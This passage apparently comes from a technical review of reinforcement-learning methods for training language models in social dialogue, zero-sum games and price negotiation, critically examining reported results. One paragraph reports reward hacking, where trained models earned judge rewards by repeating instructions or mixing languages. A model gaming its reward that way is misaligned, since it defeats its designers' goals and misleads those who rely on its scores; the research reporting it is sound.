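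Liu, Wang and colleagues also gave the trained strategist to only one of the two characters. When GPT-4o spoke for both, that character achieved less of its goal than a partner that used an untrained strategist or ReAct. The effect was clearest in competitive scenes, such as negotiations, the prisoner's dilemma and the division of scarce resources. On average, the two characters achieved the most of their goals when both had the trained strategist.

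Their explanation is that the partner never sees the written advice but can infer the strategy from the messages and exploit it. They did not test this directly. Self-play is another possible explanation. In the self-play rounds, both sides used the same strategist, so offering a compromise would often have brought one in return. Against a partner who doesn't reciprocate, the same habit gives something away for nothing. Under either explanation, the strategist had not learned to protect its side's interests against a partner unlike itself.

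Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that two trained strategists tend to bring a conversation to a Pareto-optimal outcome, where neither side could do better without making the other worse off. A higher average is consistent with this but does not establish it, because both sides might have missed a still better deal.

Some later experiments measure one side at a time. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to play every character in a conversation. They point out that when two characters have opposing goals, even perfect training could not keep raising both scores, so they had the trained model talk to its untrained version in 100 conversations. The trained model scored higher on goal completion and every other measure they reported. Among the skills that training did not directly reward, it improved most at seeking compromise.

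### Rewards from a judge model

In EPO's main experiment, GPT-4o assigns the training rewards, generates the characters' dialogue and grades the results. The strategy model could raise its score by learning what GPT-4o rates highly, without getting better at reaching its goals. A verifiable reward, such as a game result or a sale price, is harder to influence this way.

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, provide some of the best evidence on how much this matters. They trained the speaking model itself, Qwen2.5-7B, without a separate strategist. After each training conversation, GPT-4o estimated how much every message contributed to the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the program multiplied this share by the final score:

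$$r_t = G \cdot \mathcal{A}(a_t, \tau).$$

Here $G$ is the final score, and $\mathcal{A}(a_t, \tau)$ is the contribution of message $a_t$ to the whole conversation $\tau$. The method repeats this calculation for goal completion, relationship and knowledge, then rescales and averages the three results. A reward model learns to predict this average from the conversation up to that point, and GRPO uses the reward model to train the speaker one message at a time.

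When the judge based its rewards on the whole conversation, the model scored 7.81 on SOTOPIA-hard against a partner trained to imitate GPT-4o's conversations. The score fell to 6.69 when the judge had only the preceding messages, slightly below the 6.76 from imitation alone. This supports marking strategies after the conversation has ended, as EPO does.

Human raters gave the trained model a lower score for goal completion than GPT-4o did, 5.89 compared with 7.81. A version trained on goal rewards alone scored 5.80 with human raters and 7.21 with GPT-4o. Adding rewards for relationship and knowledge thus raised the score by 0.60 under GPT-4o's grading and by 0.09 under human grading. The full method still scored higher when Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with each of four other language models as the grader. The improvement over imitation is probably real, but these models may favor the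 same outputs as GPT-4o, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the human ratings.

A judge can also reward nonsense. Jiang and colleagues, who used GPT-5 both to reward and to grade their models, found that the models would repeat instructions or mix languages, and that a poor message could earn credit because the conversation ended well. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. Among other precautions, they had GPT-5 check each message and cancel the reward for bad ones. Without these precautions, training easily failed.

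### Later reward designs

Several projects have since tried to assign credit more precisely. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOIR*, borrow the Shapley value from the theory of cooperative games, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Each of the $n$ messages a character sends counts as a player, and message $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

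$N$ is the set of all the character's messages. To find $v(S)$, the program keeps only the messages in $S$ and the replies to them, simulates the rest of the conversation twice and averages the scores. The formula averages how much message $i$ raises $v$ over every order in which the messages could be added. In an example with three messages, the second raises $v$ by 1.2 if it is added first, 0.8 after the first message, 1.0 after the third and 0.6 after both. The average over the six possible orders is 0.9.

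This takes a lot of computation, so the method estimates the values from a sample of at most 200 subsets. Removing messages can also leave a conversation that makes no sense, and the value of continuing it may be weak evidence about the real conversation.

Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, use EPO's idea of writing a strategy before the message. They object that EPO does not check whether the message follows the strategy, so the judge may call a strategy critical even if the speaker ignored it and succeeded anyway. In their method, one model writes both the strategy and the message, and training improves both at once.

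The strategy earns reward for being complete, for the progress the resulting message makes, and for its likely effect, which a judge estimates by predicting how both characters will behave. The message usually earns reward for progress towards the goal. But when the judge gives several messages nearly the same progress score, the differences may be noise, so the message earns reward for following the strategy instead. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigns these rewards, and GPT-4o grades the results.

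On SOTOPIA-hard, with an unassisted GPT-4o as partner, this model scored 7.11 after imitation alone. Adding reinforcement learning raised the score to 7.20 when applied to the message, 7.45 when applied to the strategy and 7.65 when applied to both, averaged over four runs. This is better support for training strategy than EPO's own comparison, because the same model wrote the messages in every case. Removing the reward for a strategy's predicted effect lowered the score more than removing any other part. However, the judge makes that prediction, and the trained model is not rewarded for predicting its partner correctly.

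The next table compares the methods on SOTOPIA-hard when each trains Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o plays the partner without help.

| Training method | Goal score |
|---|---|
| None | 5.90 |
| EPO | 6.81 |
| Sotopia-RL, reported by Yu and colleagues | 7.17 |
| Sotopia-RL, re-run by Feng and colleagues | 6.68 |
| SAVOIR | 7.18 |
| Joint training of strategy and message | 7.65 |

SAVOIR's advantage over Sotopia-RL is 0.50 if the re-run figure is right and 0.01 if the original is. The EPO score is well below the 7.78 that Liu, Wang and colleagues reported, but the lack of a second strategist may not be the cause, because the speaker changed as well as the partner. Feng and colleagues also list almost the same EPO score, 6.82, for Qwen2.5-7B in self-play.

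These gains may not hold against other opponents. In *SocialRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with PPO and rewarded every message on six dimensions, including progress towards the goal and care for the relationship. Qwen3.5-35B wrote yes-or-no criteria for each message and checked them, and DeepSeek-v4-flash served as the judge. They also re-implemented Sotopia-RL and tested both methods on SOTOPIA-hard against four opponents. All the models in this table started from Qwen2.5-7B.

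| Opponent | Untrained | Sotopia-RL | SocialRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.38 | 6.92 | 6.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.03 | 4.68 | 6.06 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4.58 | 4.43 | 6.03 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.18 | 4.34 | 5.54 |

Sotopia-RL gained 1.54 points against Qwen2.5-7B, the model it started from, and much less against the other models, as we would expect if training mostly taught it to deal with partners like itself. But in their own tests, Yu and colleagues found an improvement over imitation with all five partners they tried, from 0.17 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 1.48 with GPT-4o. The first results also come from a rival team's re-implementation, which may fall short of the original.

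SocialRL's gains are more even, but Wang, Wang and colleagues list the same four models as its training opponents, so the table doesn't show how it would do against a new one. Against GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, training lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 6.58 to 5.94 and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 7.05 to 6.22. But both models improved against each of the three weaker opponents.

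## Self-play and fixed opponents in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game such as poker, the rules determine who wins, so researchers don't need a judge model to assign rewards. They can change the opponent while keeping the game and the reward the same, which makes it easier to see how the opponent affects training.

An early example is SPAG, from *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024). A language model plays both sides of a word game called Adversarial Taboo. The attacker receives a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it without noticing. The attacker may talk about anything related to the word but may not say it. The defender tries to work out the word without saying it by accident, and can end the game by announcing a guess, which wins if correct and loses if wrong. If the turns run out first, the game is a tie. SPAG used only this game, and its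 updates were offline, meaning the model learned from stored games rather than games it had just played.

### One model in both seats

SPIRAL, a system by Liu, Yu and colleagues, trains a model online on games that its current version has just played against itself. The main experiments start from Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters that has had no instruction tuning, which is training that teaches a model to follow requests. The model plays tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold. The players value these goods differently, so a trade can benefit both. The reward removes this shared interest by giving the winner 1 and the loser −1, or both 0 for a draw, so even when a trade makes both players richer, at most one of them gets a positive reward.

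Training repeats four steps:

1. The program picks a game, and the same model plays both seats. The prompt tells it which seat it is in, and at each turn it writes out its reasoning and then a move.
2. When the game ends, one seat receives the reward $R_0$ and the other receives $R_1 = -R_0$. Nothing before the end earns a reward.
3. The program subtracts from each reward a baseline for that game and that seat.
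4. A REINFORCE update applies the resulting advantage to all the replies from that seat.

For game $G$ and seat $p$, the baseline is a running average of past rewards:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)\,R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}.$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.95, recent games count most. Liu, Yu and colleagues call this role-conditioned advantage estimation. Suppose the first mover in tic-tac-toe expects an average reward of +0.3, so the second mover expects −0.3. The advantages are then:

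| Result for the player | Moving first | Moving second |
|---|---|---|
| Win | +0.7 | +1.3 |
| Draw | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Loss | −1.3 | −0.7 |

A win from the easier seat earns less credit than a win from the harder one, and a draw counts against the first mover but in favour of the second. (The program updates the baseline before subtracting it, which makes all these values 5% smaller.)

A single baseline for both seats would not help, because the two players' rewards cancel out and average zero however they play. In the example, subtracting zero would leave the first mover with an average advantage of +0.3, and the updates would keep the noise that a baseline is meant to remove. The seats also became unequal during training, with the first player winning 42.7% of self-play games at the start and 62.4% by step 400. Ignoring draws, the later win rate gives the first player an expected reward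 of about +0.25, close to the +0.3 in the example.

### The collapse of written reasoning

When Liu, Yu and colleagues removed the separate baselines, the model stopped writing out its reasoning. Its replies shrank from about 2,000 characters to a bare move such as "bet". With the baselines, the replies stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

They are inconsistent about when the model stopped reasoning. They say in the introduction that it happened after 200 steps, but in their account of the experiment they say it happened within the first 100. They also report that the model's score on maths problems crashed around step 150, just as the reasoning disappeared, and that the gradients fell to almost zero after step 200. A gradual decline that began before step 100 and was complete by step 200 would fit most of this, but not the claim in the introduction.

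Liu, Yu and colleagues blame noisy updates for the failure, and the gradients did swing widely before they vanished. The vanishing gradients may also explain why the model didn't recover, because policy-gradient training has few different replies to compare when a model nearly always gives the same one-word reply. But the experiment doesn't establish that every self-play system needs separate baselines, and a similar test by Yuan and colleagues had a milder result.

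### Credit for each turn and each role

Yuan and colleagues based their system, MARSHAL, on GRPO. They started from a version of Qwen3-4B that already reasons at length and trained it for 200 steps on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi. In Hanabi, a cooperative game, each player sees the partner's cards but not its own, and the two give hints and share the points for playing cards in the right order. They trained specialists on one game each and a generalist on all three. For each game, they kept a similar but harder one out of training: Connect Four, Leduc poker and a larger version of Hanabi.

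Their first change concerns the order of two operations. In the version of GRPO that rewards intermediate steps, the program first normalises every reward, using the group's mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and then adds up the results from turn $k$ to the final turn $K$. MARSHAL adds up the raw rewards first and then subtracts the average sum:

$$A_k^{\text{GRPO}} = \sum_{j=k}^{K}\frac{r_j - m}{\sigma} = \frac{R_k - (K-k+1)\,m}{\sigma}, \qquad A_k^{\text{MARSHAL}} = R_k - \overline{R}.$$

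Here $R_k$ is the total reward from turn $k$ onwards, and $\overline{R}$ is the average of all such totals in the group. In the first formula, the amount subtracted depends on how many turns remain in the game. For example, if a player earns 2 points in each of two games, one lasting 4 turns and the other 8, the average reward per turn is 1/3. Before division by $\sigma$, the opening move of the short game gets $2 - 4/3 = +0.67$ and that of the long game gets $2 - 8/3 = -0.67$, although both led to the same score. MARSHAL gives the two openings the same advantage.

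MARSHAL's formula has its own weakness because it subtracts the same $\overline{R}$ at every turn. When players collect points throughout a game, as in Hanabi, they have more left to collect at the beginning than near the end, so early moves tend to get positive advantages and late moves negative ones, regardless of how good the moves are.

The second change is to calculate $\overline{R}$ separately for each role, which serves the same purpose as SPIRAL's separate baselines.

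Yuan and colleagues tested both changes by removing them one at a time. On their scale, 0 is the worst return they observed and 100 is the best possible in theory. Paired numbers are scores for moving first and second, respectively. In tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, the opponent is a search program that simulates continuations before it moves. In poker, it is an exact or approximate equilibrium policy. In Hanabi, the model plays with a copy of itself.

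| Specialist | Its own game | Connect Four | Leduc poker | Larger Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, full method | 75.3 / 32.1 | 30.7 / 14.9 | 58.4 / 27.7 | 29.8 |
| Without turn-level credit | 74.6 / 24.2 | 26.8 / 12.3 | 48.3 / 41.3 | 19.1 |
| Without separate roles | 82.7 / 31.2 | 25.4 / 10.5 | 51.0 / 49.9 | 21.7 |
| Kuhn poker, full method | 79.0 / 22.5 | 27.6 / 12.7 | 63.9 / 62.1 | 29.4 |
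| Without turn-level credit | 92.5 / 21.0 | 29.6 / 10.9 | 32.3 / 31.2 | 23.0 |
| Without separate roles | 75.4 / 19.6 | 27.0 / 10.5 | 35.7 / 21.5 | 22.4 |

The results only partly support Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that both changes are essential. Removing either one lowered the Kuhn specialist's score in Leduc poker by about half or more, the clearest loss in the table. But the tic-tac-toe specialist did better without separate roles when it moved first in its own game, and better without either change when it played second in Leduc.

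Some of the differences are probably due to chance. Yuan and colleagues averaged results over 1,000 hands of Kuhn poker. A player wins or loses at least one chip on every hand, so the standard error of each average is at least 0.03 chips, or about 13 points on their scale for the first seat. That is roughly the gap between 79.0 and 92.5. The equilibrium opponent is also a limited test, because a player gains nothing extra by reading its play well.

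Removing the separate roles in MARSHAL did not cause anything like SPIRAL's collapse. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Unlike SPIRAL, MARSHAL penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. It also began with a model already trained to reason and ran for half as many steps.

### What the generalist learned

Yuan and colleagues also used SPIRAL's method of estimating advantages to train a model on all three of their games. The next table averages each model's scores across the two seats. The untrained model's scores are its raw returns converted to the same scale.

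| Game | Untrained | SPIRAL's estimator | MARSHAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 44.4 | 48.4 | 53.1 |
| Kuhn poker | 33.1 | 42.1 | 40.1 |
| Small Hanabi | 30.0 | 24.9 | 54.3 |
| Connect Four (new) | 15.7 | 9.7 | 20.0 |
| Leduc poker (new) | 38.2 | 6.1 | 54.6 |
| Larger Hanabi (new) | 13.9 | 5.5 | 36.8 |

MARSHAL improved on the untrained model in every game, including the three new ones. In Leduc, the gain was about 16 points by this calculation. The 28.7 points that Yuan and colleagues report is MARSHAL's lead over their SPIRAL baseline. SPIRAL's estimator did badly in all three new games, but a rival team ran that comparison, and it included a cooperative game with intermediate rewards, which Liu, Yu and colleagues had not designed SPIRAL to handle.

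The gains in new games could come from learning to give valid replies rather than from better strategy. A reply in the wrong format or over the length limit loses the game, and training teaches the model to avoid both. MARSHAL's training gives a small bonus for short replies. When Yuan and colleagues removed this bonus from the tic-tac-toe specialist's training, the share of larger Hanabi games lost to overlong replies rose from 14.3% to 27.3%, and the score fell from 29.8 to 20.1. Learning to stay within the length limit would also help explain why training on tic-tac-toe, a competitive game, raised the score in small Hanabi, a cooperative one, from 30.0 to 50.5.

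### What a win rate says about progress

Liu, Yu and colleagues compared self-play with training against three fixed opponents: a random player, Mistral-Small-3, and Google's small commercial model Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Training against the random player failed. The table compares the win rates of the model trained against Gemini and the self-play model, which played against its own version from 16 steps earlier.

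| Training step | Trained against Gemini, playing Gemini | Self-play, playing its earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

The model trained against Gemini learned to beat it, but its score on maths and science tests ended slightly below where it had started, whereas self-play raised the score considerably. Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that the Gemini-trained model's win rate rose to 62.5% because it exploited a static opponent, while the self-play model's win rate stayed at 50 to 52% because its opponent kept improving.

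The win rates don't establish either conclusion. A player that meets a near copy of itself wins about half its games whether both are improving, staying the same or getting worse. Small advantages can add up only if strength is transitive. Suppose each version beats the version from 16 steps earlier 51% of the time. If the advantages accumulate as chess ratings assume, the final version would have a 72% win rate against the first after 24 intervals. If the strategies beat each other in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, the final version could be no better than the first. In a small sample, a player with no advantage could also win 51% of its games by chance.

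To detect progress, researchers need a fixed opponent that is not used in training. Against a larger Gemini model, Gemini-2.0-Flash, the self-play model's average win rate in the three training games rose from 12.5% to 67.4% over 400 steps. This is better evidence of improvement than the other model's 62.5%, because the self-play model had not trained against Gemini. However, Liu, Yu and colleagues also report a second evaluation, apparently of the same model against the same opponent, in which the average was only 47.1%. They don't explain the difference. Many of the percentages in the first evaluation are multiples of one sixteenth, so it may have used very few games.

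Self-play also gives a more useful training signal than a strong fixed opponent. At step 16 the model lost every game to Gemini. If all the rewards are −1, the baseline moves towards −1 and the advantages towards 0, so training doesn't favour good moves over bad ones. Self-play produces roughly equal numbers of wins and losses from the beginning. A fixed opponent of suitable strength might give a similarly useful signal, but Liu, Yu and colleagues did not match their opponents to the model's level.

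### Fixed opponents in MARSHAL

Yuan and colleagues trained a second tic-tac-toe specialist against the search program, set to 100 simulations per move. Their main test used the same program at the same setting, and another test used a stronger setting of 1,000 simulations. Some scores below are raw returns converted to the paper's scale.

| Test | Untrained | Self-play | Fixed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
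| Tic-tac-toe, 100 simulations | 70.2 / 18.6 | 75.3 / 32.1 | 88.0 / 42.0 |
| Tic-tac-toe, 1,000 simulations | 31.3 / 15.7 | 36.1 / 31.1 | 31.1 / 41.9 |
| Connect Four | 26.9 / 4.4 | 30.7 / 14.9 | 20.4 / 5.7 |
| Small Hanabi | 30.0 | 50.5 | 34.9 |
| Larger Hanabi | 13.9 | 29.8 | 12.2 |

The specialist trained against the fixed opponent played much better against that opponent than the self-play model did. When it moved first against a stronger setting of the same program, which searched further, it lost this advantage and scored no better than the untrained model. It had apparently learned to exploit mistakes that the program no longer made at that setting. When it moved second, it kept its lead over the self-play model, so part of what it had learned was sound defence. In Connect Four it did worse than the self-play model whether it moved first or second, and when it moved first it also did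 worse than the untrained model.

The Kuhn poker specialist trained against the equilibrium policy scored 76.2 and 15.6 in Kuhn poker, close to the self-play specialist's scores, but exactly zero in every other game. Yuan and colleagues call this "strategic mode collapse", but invalid output is the more likely explanation. The model's raw returns in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four were −1.000 from both seats, so it lost every game. The untrained model won more tic-tac-toe games than it lost when it moved first against the weaker setting, and it's hard to lose 1,000 games in a row to that program through poor strategy alone. Under the rules in the prompts, a reply in the wrong format loses immediately. In Hanabi such a reply forfeits all the points, and the model's average there was 0.000.

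In Leduc poker, the model lost an average of 1.003 chips a hand from the second seat, almost exactly the one chip that each player stakes at the start. This is consistent with giving up each hand at once, by folding or giving an invalid reply. Perhaps the model kept answering "pass" or "bet", which are the two legal moves in Kuhn poker but are not legal in any of the other games. This is a guess, because Yuan and colleagues don't report how often its replies were invalid. Its scores on maths problems were close to those of the untrained model, so it had not lost its general ability to reason.

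The zeros are therefore weak evidence that a fixed opponent teaches bad strategy, since they may come from one training run that went wrong. The choice of opponent may also have contributed. Against equilibrium play, bluffing and not bluffing earn the same on average, so the rewards contain little information about which habits to keep.

### Comparison with ordinary instruction tuning

SPIRAL's largest gains are relative to a base model that could barely play. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the base model won 17.5% of tic-tac-toe games and 21.5% of Kuhn poker games, while a player moving at random won 24.5% and 31.3%. At the start of self-play, games averaged 1.69 moves. Tic-tac-toe can't be won before the fifth move, so many of these games probably ended with an illegal move. The model must have learned partly how to make legal moves.

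An ordinary instruction-tuned model can already do that, so it is a better baseline. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested one alongside the model trained on all three games. They added three games that were not used in training. In Snake, players steer around a grid without crashing. In Pig Dice, a player can keep rolling for more points but loses the turn's points on a 1. In Truth and Deception, one player tries to mislead the other about which statement is true. The figures are win rates against Gemini-2.0-Flash.

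| Game | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 17.5% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| Kuhn poker | 21.5% | 48.5% | 53.9% |
| Simple Negotiation | 15.6% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| Snake (new) | 7.8% | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Pig Dice (new) | 0.2% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| Truth and Deception (new) | 49.6% | 75.5% | 84.0% |
| Average | 18.7% | 57.6% | 59.5% |

Self-play more than tripled the base model's average, but left it only 1.9 points above the instruction-tuned model's. The self-play model was ahead in five games, including all the new ones, and 13 points behind in negotiation, one of the games it had practised. Self-play reached this level without examples of good play, but the result gives little reason to think that it taught more strategy than ordinary training does.

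Self-play looks better than imitation. Liu, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on 25,000 winning games played by Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, then tested it and the self-play model on harder versions of the training games.

| Version of the game | Base model | Imitation | SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, 3×3 (trained) | 17.5% | 46.9% | 54.3% |
| Tic-tac-toe, 5×5 | 5.5% | 17.8% | 27.3% |
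| Kuhn poker, 3 cards (trained) | 21.5% | 43.6% | 53.9% |
| Kuhn poker, 5 cards | 21.9% | 28.6% | 50.1% |
| Negotiation, 5 resources (trained) | 15.6% | 26.7% | 33.2% |
| Negotiation, 8 resources | 5.5% | 8.7% | 31.0% |

In poker and negotiation, the self-play model lost only a few points on larger versions of the games, while the model trained by imitation lost most of its gains. This suggests that self-play taught something more general than memorised positions, at least about the rules and structure of these games. The result is weaker evidence that it taught the model to reason about opponents, because the kind of opponent stayed the same.

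Another pair of results shows that testing against only one opponent can overstate a model's skill. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained a specialist on each game and had the specialists play each other at Pig Dice. The negotiation specialist won 98.6% of its games against Gemini-2.0-Flash but only 1.1% against the other two specialists.

### Self-play can overfit too

A model that plays only against itself may learn to beat its own habits. *PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports something like this in the video game Minecraft. Its agent, TactiCrafter, uses GPT-4o to control a team of two players in two-minute matches. The model's weights stay fixed, so the agent adapts to opponents only through written notes. After each match, it revises these notes on its tactics, how the game works, and what the other team seems to be doing.

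Schipper and colleagues had the agent play 20 matches against a copy of itself, testing it every five matches against a set of hand-written opponents. In Mushroom War, where teams mostly gather mushrooms in their own area, its average points difference in these tests improved from −8 to −1.8 after 15 matches. In Dash & Dine, where teams compete for crops and can destroy each other's, it worsened from 3 to −5.2 after 20. Their explanation is that the opponent's strategy matters more in Dash & Dine, so tactics suited to playing a copy of the agent failed against other opponents.

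A second experiment supports this. The agent played one hand-written opponent five times and then met either the same opponent or a different one.

| Game and next opponent | Points difference | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom War, same | 0.33 | 33% |
| Mushroom War, different | −3.65 | 33% |
| Dash & Dine, same | 2.73 | 60% |
| Dash & Dine, different | −2.04 | 44% |

Some of the agent's adaptation to its opponent was of no use against others. It still did better against a different opponent than in its first match, when it had no experience, so it had also learned something general. Removing its notes about the other team only lowered the overall win rate from 46% to 45%.

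Schipper and colleagues' experiments were small, with three repetitions, and results varied a lot between matches. Prompted agents may also overfit differently from trained models. One remedy the researchers propose is to erase the notes on the opponent and keep those on how the game works. That would be much harder in a model trained by reinforcement learning, whose weights don't store the two kinds of knowledge separately.

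### Training against a population

Playing against many past versions is the standard precaution against this kind of overfitting. Xia, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Strategic Optimization*, tried it with language models in competitive Pokémon, in which two players battle with teams of creatures. Their method, ISO-LLM, first trains the model to imitate expert games, then trains it with GRPO. The reward model estimates the long-run value of each action, so a move with a short-term loss can still earn a high reward.

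Xia and colleagues trained four versions in sequence, V0 to V3, each against all its predecessors. V3 won 66% of its games against V0, and the margins of V1, V2 and V3 over the version before were 8, 5 and 4 percentage points. If those margins mean win rates of 58%, 55% and 54%, and strength adds up as chess ratings assume, V3 should beat V0 about 66% of the time, as it did. So the results show no sign of cycling, in which a later version beats its immediate predecessor but loses to an older one. But the study did not train a comparison model by ordinary self-play, so the improvement may not come from training against the whole population. V3 had also trained against V0, so beating it doesn't establish that V3 could play well against an unfamiliar opponent.

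In a separate Pokémon test against GPT-4o, Qwen3-1.7B won 40% of its games before training, 61% after imitating experts and 70% after reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came before the model had trained against any opponent.

ISO-LLM also tries to predict what Xia and colleagues call the strategic context, a label for a situation the player can't observe directly, such as how its opponents are adapting. The method keeps a separate policy for each label. The player acts using the policy for the predicted label, then updates the policy for the label that turns out to be correct. Xia and colleagues bound how much worse a player does than if it had used the best fixed policy for each context. The bound grows with the number of wrong predictions and with how much payoffs vary within a context, but correctly predicted changes of context don't increase it.

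In six-player poker, the predicted label helped mainly when it determined which policy acted. Plain GRPO won 2.7 big blinds per 100 hands, and giving the model the label as extra input raised this to 3.1. Using the label to switch between policies raised it to 6.3, and using the true label instead gave 6.8.

The full method, including the reward model, earned between 12.4 and 18.6 against mixtures of other agents, and 1.5 against five copies of itself. Six identical players must average zero over all the seats, so the 1.5 roughly indicates the error in these figures. By that standard, the gain from switching policies is probably real, but the difference between predicted and true labels is too small to interpret.

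## Bargaining experiments with economic rewards

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook (2017) trained small neural networks to negotiate in English, using a game in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. The whole pile is worth 10 points to each player, but each has different private values for the items, so one may care mostly about the hats. If the players' final claims don't describe the same split, both score 0.

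The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people. The resulting models wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so Lewis and colleagues trained one of them further with REINFORCE, using its score as the reward. They kept its partner, a copy of the imitator, frozen because the messages drifted away from human language when they updated both agents. The score rewards a good division of the items, so it doesn't penalize two agents that adapt to each other for using words differently from people. As a further precaution, they followed every four reinforcement-learning updates with one update on the human dialogues.

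The experiments also tested planning. Before each turn, the agent wrote ten candidate messages, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the one with the best average result. The scores below count a failed negotiation as 0.

| Agent | Score against the imitator | Agreements | Score against people | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
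| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score by 1.7 points against its training partner, the imitator, but lowered it by 0.4 points against people. The trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. This worked better on the imitator than on people, who often walked away even though this left them with nothing. When people agreed to a deal, the trained agent earned 6.4 points and the imitator earned 6.2.

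Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, returned to this game with a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They varied how much the players' interests conflict by rewarding player 1 with

$$R_1 = X + \lambda Y,$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the two players' item scores. The original game has $\lambda = 0$, while $\lambda = 1$ makes it fully cooperative and $\lambda = -1$ makes it zero-sum. In each of up to ten rounds, the model played 500 games against itself, and they fine-tuned it on the dialogues with above-average scores. This is cruder than a policy gradient, because every dialogue above the average counts equally and the rest drop out.

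In the original game, training raised the model's average score from 0.4 to 5.8 in self-play and from 0.8 to 4.9 against people. The model learned to reach agreement more often, but there is little sign that it learned to get better deals. The share of games ending in agreement rose from 6.8% to 96.4% in self-play and from 13.3% to 76.5% against people. Dividing each average score by the agreement rate gives about 6 points per completed deal, before and after training, with either kind of partner. Liao and colleagues also found that, among completed games with people, scores had almost no correlation with the amount of training.

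The model's language narrowed but stayed readable. In the original game, dialogues grew shorter and used fewer distinct words. In the zero-sum version, the model became better at reaching agreements with itself, but its results against GPT-4 didn't improve.

### A buyer rewarded for what it saves

In the price negotiations described in the first section, the improvement came more from better prices than from extra deals. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, as the buyer, and a frozen copy of the same model played the seller. They used 802 real Amazon products for training and 128 for testing. In each of 60 training iterations, the buyer negotiated eight times over each of 64 products, and GRPO compared the eight results for each product. The buyer could send at most six messages per negotiation.

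The training used no human dialogues and no penalty for moving away from the original model. The frozen seller probably limited any drift in the buyer's language, since the buyer had to keep writing messages that an ordinary model would understand.

The reward for a purchase is $(B-P)/|B-C|$, as in the first section. With a budget $B$ of 50 dollars and a cost $C$ of 30, a price $P$ of 35 earns 0.75, because the buyer keeps three quarters of the 20 dollars of gains. The program limits the reward to between −1 and 1. A reply in the wrong format or an offer above the budget earns −1.

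Now suppose the seller's cost is 60. The program doesn't let the seller accept less, so the best possible purchase gives $(50-60)/10 = -1$. At 65 dollars the formula gives −1.5, which the limit raises to −1. Walking away is the right choice because it earns 0. Whenever the seller's cost exceeds the buyer's budget, every purchase earns exactly −1, because the price is never below the cost and the buyer overspends by at least the full gap between budget and cost. Liu, Chen and colleagues incorrectly describe the penalty in these cases as graded between −1 and 0. The fixed penalty is still enough to teach the buyer to leave, and its average reward in these cases rose from −0.438 to near 0 during training.

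### The four phases of training

Liu, Chen and colleagues divide the training run into four phases:

1. Low opening offers (iterations 0 to 12). The untrained buyer opens close to its budget. It quickly learns to open much lower, and its share of the gains rises.
2. Deadlock (12 to 20). The opening offers become so low that the seller keeps refusing, and the deal rate reaches its lowest point. The average reward levels off, because a few excellent purchases offset many zeros.
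3. Concession (20 to 30). The buyer opens slightly higher, and the deal rate recovers.
4. Persuasion (30 to 60). The opening offers fall again, but this time about 90% of negotiations still end in a deal.

Two negotiations over a bottle of cologne with a list price of 70 dollars show how training changed the buyer. The buyer's budget is 56 dollars and the seller's cost is 23.24. The untrained buyer offers 50, and the seller asks for 60. The buyer then reveals its budget by offering all 56, which the seller accepts, for a reward of 0. The trained buyer opens at 10 dollars. The seller says it can't go below 30, and the buyer offers 25. When the seller asks for 35, the buyer bluffs that 30 is its final price. The seller accepts, and the reward is $26/32.76 = 0.79$.

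Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute the last phase to increasingly sophisticated persuasion. The evidence for this is thin because training changed the buyer's prices as well as its words, and they didn't test the two separately, for example by keeping the offers and replacing the messages with neutral text. In the cologne example, the seller named 30 dollars as its limit in its first reply, and the buyer got that price. An extreme opening offer followed by measured concessions might have worked with much plainer wording. They also describe the last phase inconsistently, saying in the main text that conversations grew longer, but in the appendix that conversations settled at a shorter length when a profitable deal was possible.

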